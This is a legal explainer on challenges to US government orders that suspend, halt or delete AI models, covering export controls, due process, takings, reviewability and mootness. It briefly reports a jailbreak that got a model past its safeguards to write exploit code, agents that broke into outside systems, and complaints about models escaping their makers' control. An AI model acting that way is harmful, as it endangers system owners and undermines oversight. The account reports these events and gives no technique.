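# Legal challenges to government orders shutting down AI systems: takings, due process and compensation

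## What a shutdown order does and which claims it can meet

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to suspend access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, to stop its development or internal use, or to delete it. A company can challenge the order in court, and United States law gives it four main arguments: that the official had no power to issue the order, that the company did not get a fair hearing, that the order restrains speech, and that the government took property without paying for it. The remedy depends on which argument succeeds. A company can still have its model shut down after proving a taking, and it can go without compensation for the months it lost if it proves only that the official lacked power.

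### What there is to shut down

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is physically a set of very large files. These files hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use them) can run the model on suitable hardware.

A developer produces the weights by training the model. They start as random numbers, and a program adjusts each one to reduce the model's errors as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to start over after a crash.

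Most people use leading models through hosted access. The developer keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore cut everyone off within minutes. If it has published the weights for download, it cannot do this, because other people have copies on their own computers and an order addressed to the developer will not recover them.

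### Four orders and what each costs

An order to suspend access cuts off the developer's customers but leaves its other assets in place. If a court later lifts the order, the company can restart its servers, but that does not restore the revenue lost in the meantime, and some customers will have moved to a rival. Frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) also become outdated quickly, so a year's suspension could use up most of a model's commercial life even though its weights remain intact.

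An order to stop training affects a product that does not exist yet. The developer can keep its last checkpoint and resume from there, so this order is also reversible, at least technically. Meanwhile, the company keeps paying for chips and staff, and competitors not subject to the order pull ahead.

An order that only withdraws a model from the public lets the developer keep using it internally. Developers use their models in-house to write code, run experiments and generate training data for later models, sometimes long before a public release and sometimes without one. An order that also forbids internal use deprives the developer of a tool as well as a product and, unless it includes an exception, prevents the developer from studying the fault that prompted it. The developer can resume internal use when the order ends. Outsiders will find it harder to check that internal use has stopped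 than that a public service has been shut down.

An order to delete the weights is the only one that nobody can reverse once it is carried out. A developer that still had its data and code could train again at roughly the original cost, but it would get a similar model, not the same one, because training is partly random. Deletion also achieves little unless it includes backups, checkpoints and copies held by business partners. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, settled with the photo-storage company Everalbum on terms that required it to delete models built from its users' pictures. Because Everalbum agreed, no judge had to decide whether the agency could have imposed those terms on an unwilling company.

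### Three routes to a halt

The quickest route is an agency order. Officials who believe a statute gives them the power can act without asking a judge first, and the company must then sue to overturn the order. The June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline was an agency order.

A legislature can also write the halt into a statute, or create a new power for an agency to use, as bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would do. A company shut down directly by statute can still bring speech and property claims, but it cannot argue that an official exceeded the law. It will also struggle to claim a right to a hearing, because the Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that lawmakers need not hear each person whom a general rule affects.

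The remaining route is an injunction, a judge's order to do something or stop doing it. Someone other than the developer has to sue, and the developer responds as a defendant, normally before any halt takes effect. Several requests for such injunctions were before American courts in late 2026.

In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, the office of state attorney general James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The case went to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported that September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would last while the case is undecided. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, he asked the Highlands County circuit court to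 stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's wording as "third-party approved safety guardrails". The order would stop training, but OpenAI could end it by putting those safeguards in place.

Stan lists requests in the motion that go well beyond training. Florida wants to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT (a partial suspension of access), stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations. As evidence, Florida cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, an Australian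 health department site. Florida also cited statements by OpenAI's leaders in favour of slowing down, and the state's lawyers wrote that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

By then OpenAI had voluntarily paused the training of its most capable models. Its spokesperson responded to the motion by saying that the company wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) noted that court records still showed Florida's motion as pending in mid-November, and no news of a ruling had followed by early December. If the judge reaches the request, one difficulty will be that the June complaint sought to stop practices in Florida,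 while OpenAI has its headquarters in California. It is far from obvious that a state consumer law lets a county court govern how a company in California trains its models.

Another request comes from private plaintiffs. Four nonprofits announced it on November 12 in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026): Public Citizen itself, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, described the goal as an order against developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

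- having AI build better versions of itself, known as recursive self-improvement
- working towards AI that equals or surpasses people across the board
- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that could slip out of their makers' hands

Bot Mutiny is a minor outlet, and it wrongly has OpenAI's pause following Florida's filing, but it did review a copy of the complaint.

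The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to seek an injunction or the return of money but not damages. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the community at large. They must first show that they can sue under the statute, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Swenson reports that they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided the spending is separate from the lawsuit. Showing that developing a model is itself unlawful looks much harder. No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and no ruling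 on the suit had been reported by early December.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that they seek penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Press accounts of all these cases describe attempts to stop future work or restrict deployment, and none mentions a request to delete existing weights.

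An injunction also changes who pays if the order was wrong. A California court that grants a preliminary injunction must normally require the plaintiff to post security, and a defendant who later proves that the plaintiff had no right to the injunction can recover losses up to that amount. Four nonprofits could hardly cover the losses a halt would cause five of the world's largest AI developers. Under Florida's rules, a judge can excuse the state from posting a bond.

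### What each claim can win

The claim that an agency lacked the power to issue a shutdown order rests on statutes rather than the Constitution. An agency has only the powers that statutes give it, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, requires courts to "set aside" agency action that exceeds those powers. A developer that wins can switch its model back on, but it cannot use the Act to recover its losses, because the Act allows suits against the federal government only for relief "other than money damages". The agency could still issue a new order under a statute that authorizes it, and Congress could pass such a statute if none exists.

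The claim to a hearing rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Companies count as persons for this purpose. A company that wins this claim gets notice of the case against it, a chance to answer, and often relief from the order in the meantime. After the hearing, the agency may issue the same order again. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a case about suspended schoolchildren, the Supreme Court held that officials who denied a hearing owed no more than a dollar if a proper hearing would have ended the same way and the denial itself had caused no proven injury.

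The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts apply it to agencies and judges as well. A win on speech grounds is more durable than a procedural one because the government cannot cure the violation by holding a hearing or passing a statute. It has to narrow its order or justify it better. The developer's difficulty is in first persuading a court that running a model or distributing its weights is speech.

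The Fifth Amendment ends with the takings clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". A developer that wins a claim under it receives money, normally the market value of what the government took.

These constitutional limits also bind the states, through the Fourteenth Amendment. They apply too, though less straightforwardly, when a private group obtains the halt. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court treated a judge's application of state law in a private lawsuit as government action, so the five developers can raise the First Amendment against the nonprofits. It is less clear whether a court ruling can be a taking. Four justices thought it could in *Stop the Beach Renourishment v. Florida Department of Environmental Protection* (2010), one short of a majority.

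### Why a taking usually ends in payment

The takings clause forbids the government to take property without compensation, so a government that takes and pays has complied, and a judge has nothing to prohibit. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to information in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It refused to stop a federal agency from using and disclosing a pesticide maker's trade secrets because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) made it easier for owners to bring takings claims against local governments in federal court, but the Court repeated that injunctions are generally unavailable where an owner has an adequate way to obtain payment.

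Two wartime seizures show the difference between compensating an owner for a seizure and ending it. In 1943 the federal government took control of coal mines to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), after the seizure had ended, the Supreme Court upheld an award of a little over $2,000 to one owner for operating losses. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the owners got them back because the Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no power to seize them.

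An owner may still seek an injunction if the government takes property for something other than a public use, or if the law leaves no adequate way to claim payment. A shutdown order fits neither exception well if the agency justifies it by public safety and the government accepts suits for compensation. A developer that wants its model back will usually have to show that the agency lacked authority, failed to follow required procedure, or violated the developer's right to free speech.

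Deletion leaves that developer in the worst position, because those arguments help only while the weights still exist. After deletion, a court can set the order aside but can't restore the weights. Compensation may not be available either, because a takings claim normally presupposes that the government acted with authority. A developer that has proved the agency had no authority may therefore have weakened its own claim for compensation.

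## Testing whether the agency had the power to give the order

When the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The department withdrew its order after 18 days, before any judge decided whether those rules cover people's use of a chatbot. The rules as now written probably cover much less than the department assumed.

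### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Freifeld reported for Reuters on June 15 that, according to a person close to the company, the government had also approved the release.

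At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He asserted an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but did not give the facts behind that judgment.

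The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company switched off both models for everyone that night.

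The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his version of events, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and the flaws it turned up were minor and already public.

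Anthropic then repeated the Amazon exercise with other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had the most to gain from these results, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had publicly taken its side. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

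Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The San Jose company, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order shut out. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion asked the court to set the order aside because it exceeded the export-control statute. It also planned to seek an injunction in the meantime because, according to the complaint quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact".

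The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff, and a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls and confirmed this on X, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. No court ruled on the order. Legion dropped its suit after Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion.

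### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or activity. Commerce can send such a letter without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the normal use, in which a chip company learns privately that it needs a licence to supply particular Chinese customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Commerce had never used such a letter to cut off all foreigners.

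Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), as his authority. The statute, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress authorised letters of this kind.

The word "identified" poses a problem for the government. Subsection (a) sets up a process for several agencies to identify emerging technologies essential to national security together, and it requires a public comment period. An interim letter lets Commerce act before it has written a regulation but, on a natural reading, does not let it skip identifying the technology.

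Four House members, two from each party, raised this with Lutnick on June 18, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*. Kessler answered at the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. But he was comparing these letters with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, so his answer does not explain the identification step in § 4817. The government could cite Commerce's November 2018 request for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but a request covering the entire field is a weak basis for controlling two particular models almost eight years later.

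An exception in the same section could matter more. It forbids the Secretary to use § 4817 against anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. Congress wrote this protection into § 4817, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as a feature of the emergency-powers statute that the export regulations lack. Legion raised the protection in its complaint, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on it when he blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok. The protection is harder to apply to a chatbot's answers, because the Treasury Department reads it as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction.

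Lutnick also relied on a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* applies this power to "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, military intelligence work in certain countries. These include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order also covered a Canadian programmer in Canada, which is not one of the listed countries.

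The government would answer that it was worried about diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto under a false name, and a control limited to China would therefore achieve little. This is a serious argument, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give it some factual basis. But it is hard to call exports "specific" when the order limits neither the country, nor the user, nor the purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Applying for a licence would not have helped Anthropic much either, since the regulation sets a presumption of refusal.

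### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country. For example, a company exports a controlled design to China if one of its engineers in Texas shows it to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

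These definitions fit model weights well but fit a customer's conversation badly. A developer that sends the weights abroad has sent the whole model, and one that lets a foreign employee open the files has probably released technology. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when inspection "reveals" it to a foreign person or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A Fable 5 customer receives only answers, not the weights or the code. An order confined to the weights would have left the public service running but, as Rozenshtein points out, would have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

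Commerce's own advice supports the narrow reading. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security told a company that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules and that the seller did not have to ask customers their nationality. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software" when foreigners use software that stays on an American server.

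The government can fairly reply that the 2014 letter also said "there may be export of technology" in such cases, and that neither opinion concerned software able to write attack code. But companies have relied on these opinions for years. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule when the change would cause unfair surprise. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Commerce would therefore have to persuade a judge that its reading was the better one.

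Congress seems to have shared the narrow view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The vote suggests many members thought existing law did not already cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

Commerce may be able to improve its position without waiting for that bill. In the statute, "export" "includes" shipments abroad and releases to foreigners, whereas in the regulation it "means" those things. The department could try to widen its own definition to cover remote access, arguing that the word "includes" in the statute permits this. Until it changes the regulation, the narrower definition binds it.

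### The government's better arguments

Commerce could argue that access is equivalent to a release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If a competitor can reproduce much of what a model can do from enough answers, keeping the weights on a server in the United States protects those capabilities less than it seems to.

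Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation with reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an ordinary chat one. The comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad does count as an export. Distillation also requires asking questions in bulk, so it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

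A more promising argument is based on the model's answers rather than its weights. The statute defines "technology" as including information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". If a model gives a foreign user working instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, those instructions could be technology, and the model has plainly delivered them, whether or not the user saw the weights. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such outputs.

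That theory would support an order to block particular kinds of answer. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones, which would reopen the dispute about the Amazon report. Lutnick did not rely on this theory either. His letter controlled the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts normally judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers could not easily substitute better grounds later.

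Commerce can also restrict what Americans do to help certain foreign users, which lets it regulate a hosted service without calling it an export. According to the 2009 opinion, even a service outside the export rules needs a licence if the provider knows it will directly assist in making missiles or chemical or biological weapons. In 2021 the department added restrictions on activities that support military intelligence, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. Commerce could use these restrictions to stop a developer from serving a Chinese military intelligence unit, but they would not justify cutting off Canadian programmers. Neither these restrictions nor the export rules offer an obvious basis for ordering a developer to stop training or delete its weights.

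### When an old, general law has to support a halt

A future administration might try to base one of those broader halts on a statute that Congress passed for another purpose. Courts have several ways to test whether the statute authorizes the halt.

The starting point is *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case. President Truman cited no statute when he seized the mills to keep them running through a threatened strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the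 weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

Lutnick had a stronger legal position than Truman because he could cite a statute. If a court found that the statute did not cover hosted access, the government would have to argue that Congress had tacitly accepted the practice. That argument succeeded in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), where the Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Presidents have no such history of switching off commercial software.

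The major questions doctrine is a newer test. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court required "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of such economic and political importance. It was especially suspicious because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old statute, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

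An order halting all frontier training under a decades-old law would clearly trigger the major questions doctrine. The Anthropic letter is a closer case. It cut off hundreds of millions of people and was the first of its kind, but it concerned only two models from one company, and Congress wrote the 2018 Act with emerging technologies in mind. The government would also argue that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made that argument in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), but the Court has not adopted it.

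The tariff case tested a general law in an area close to foreign affairs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not give him that power. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) notes that six justices agreed on the meaning of the text. Three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading was enough.

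A developer could use the ruling to argue that a broad verb like "regulate" does not give the president every tool he finds useful, even in a declared emergency. The ruling would help less if the president used the same Act to bar foreigners from using a model. The Act expressly lets him block and prohibit transactions, and a ban looks much more like those powers than a tax does. The Treasury already uses the Act to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia.

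The developer would have a stronger argument based on the Act's own limits. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the property or transaction must involve a foreign interest, so the Act is a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model at home or serving American customers. The protection for informational materials applies here too.

Winning such a case can also take so long that the model becomes outdated. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the lower courts put their rulings against the tariffs on hold, so importers kept paying them until the Supreme Court decided.

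### The position after the order

The June 30 letter did not resolve whether the agency had the power to give the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included working with the government on standards for future releases. He set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no hearing.

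Trump's executive order of June 2, signed ten days before the Anthropic letter, set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to new models, up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". At the July hearing, Kessler called the order the current framework and said he expected more rules on frontier releases. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

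OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. As long as developers agree to such requests, Commerce does not need to send another letter, and no court gets the chance to decide whether it has the power to send one.

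## Getting a court to review the order and suspend it

A developer could lose in court even if it is right that a chatbot's answer is not an export. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), judges normally decide whether an agency has read its powers correctly. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the APA, and a case is very hard to win under the review that remains. The government can also withdraw an order before any judge rules on it.

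### Who can sue, and over what

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The developer named in the order has standing almost automatically. Anthropic had to switch off two products and faced penalties if it refused.

Customers have to show more, because the government did not address the order to them. Commerce's letter covered the Canadian developers of Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June 2026. American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The government could argue that Anthropic's choice caused their loss, but that argument would probably fail. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court let plaintiffs sue over injuries that would come from other people's predictable reactions to a government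 decision. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules that bound only car makers, because the rules would reduce fuel sales.

An individual subscriber has a weaker claim, but it might still succeed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, held in *Orangeburg v. FERC* (2017) that losing the chance to buy a desired product can count as an injury.

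Customers' suits matter because a developer may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did. But after *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction normally protects only the plaintiffs who asked for it. If Legion had won, the judge might have restored access to the model only for Legion.

Under the APA, the plaintiff also needs a final agency action. *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) requires that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal consequences. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would easily meet this test, since it took effect at once and threatened penalties. An informal request, like the one that led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, probably would not, so a developer that complies with one usually gives up both its launch date and its chance of review.

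### What the export-control statute takes away

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's functions under that Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). A developer therefore cannot use the APA to challenge an export-control order as "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for attacking a decision that lacks good reasons or evidence.

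The exemption also weakens challenges based on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling against deference to agencies. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the ruling is a particular worry for Commerce's export bureau, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's instruction that judges decide questions of law for themselves, and § 4821(a) makes that instruction inapplicable.

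The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has read the exemption very broadly. In 2020, twenty-two states and the District of Columbia challenged two rules that moved computer files for 3D-printed guns from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. A district judge blocked the State Department's rule, partly because of procedural faults he saw in the Commerce Department's rule. The appeals court threw out his injunction by two votes to one.

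Judge Nelson's (2021) majority opinion in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* rested on sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Most plaintiffs rely on the consent in the APA. Nelson reasoned that by exempting Commerce from the APA, Congress had withdrawn this consent and made the department's export decisions "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

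Courts in Washington have been more willing to hear these cases. When the delivery company FedEx challenged Commerce's export rules there, the government made the same immunity argument, and Judge Bates (2020) rejected it in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. FedEx claimed that Commerce had acted ultra vires, or beyond the powers Congress gave it. Courts heard such claims long before the APA existed, and under older precedents an official who exceeds his statutory authority does not share the government's immunity. Bates also pointed out that § 4821(a) rules out review under the APA but does not mention judicial review in general.

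The two rulings are compatible because the states argued their case under the APA and FedEx did not. Still, a developer based in California would be wise to sue in Washington, as Legion did.

### FedEx's Hail Mary

FedEx sued the Commerce Department in 2019 and got a hearing, but lost. It argued that the department could not punish a carrier that did not know what was in a package. FedEx handles about 15 million packages a day, and Commerce had twice accused it of aiding illegal exports by delivering restricted goods. FedEx had settled six alleged violations for $370,000 and another 53 for $500,000.

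On appeal, the government stopped disputing that the court could hear the ultra vires claim and argued over how bad the agency's mistake had to be. FedEx wanted something close to ordinary review. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, refused, because that would have restored the very lawsuit that Congress had abolished. She set out three conditions for an ultra vires claim:

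- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review.
- The plaintiff has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

"Garden-variety errors of law or fact" do not satisfy the last condition. Millett, borrowing from an earlier case, called an ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". FedEx could not meet the test because the statute's ban on aiding violations does not mention knowledge, while neighbouring provisions do. Precedent was also against FedEx. Millett added that judges owe the executive substantial deference on export controls because those controls concern national security.

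The same court applied the test again that month in *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*, where a Chinese textile maker argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to a company over human rights abuses. The textile maker lost, in an opinion by Judge Katsas (2022). In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court adopted much the same strict test and repeated the football metaphor.

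This test would change which arguments against Lutnick's letter are worth making. The claim that answering a prompt is not an export is strong under ordinary review but rather weak under this test. The statute's definition of "export" does not expressly exclude hosted access, so Commerce's reading may be wrong without being plainly forbidden. The claim that Commerce skipped the interagency process for identifying emerging technologies is stronger, because Congress made that process part of the power itself. The statutory protection for informational materials is at least a specific prohibition, though a judge would have to find that a model's answers clearly fall within it. Even then, the developer would also need to defeat Lutnick's reliance on a separate regulation.

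Courts can also hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court would not read a statute as barring them unless Congress clearly intended that. Bates considered FedEx's argument that punishing an innocent carrier was so irrational that it violated due process. He rejected it because an economic regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and almost every export control has one.

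Courts look more closely at claims about speech or the lack of a hearing. Anthropic won on both in another dispute, after the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process before applying the label.

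### When the government withdraws the order first

A federal court cannot decide a case that has become moot, meaning that no ruling would make any practical difference to the parties. Legion dropped its suit after Fable 5 came back, so the government never had to argue that the case was moot, an argument that might well have failed.

A defendant that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that it is unlikely to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because the promise did not rule out relisting him for doing the same things in future. Lutnick promised even less, since he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement on Anthropic.

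A firmer commitment from the government can end the case. *Visa Suit Tossed After DHS Restored Students' Status* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Washington judge dismissed a student's suit as moot after the government restored the student's visa status and indicated that it had no plans to cancel visas again based on criminal database searches.

A plaintiff can also argue that the dispute is likely to recur but will always end too soon for a court to decide it. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated two years as too short to complete judicial review, so 18 days would qualify. The plaintiff would still have to show a reasonable chance of facing the same treatment again.

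Mootness can even lead a court to vacate an existing ruling. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a gun maker's appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. A claim for compensation is less likely to become moot, since the government can still pay for past losses after it lifts the order.

### Suspending the order while the case continues

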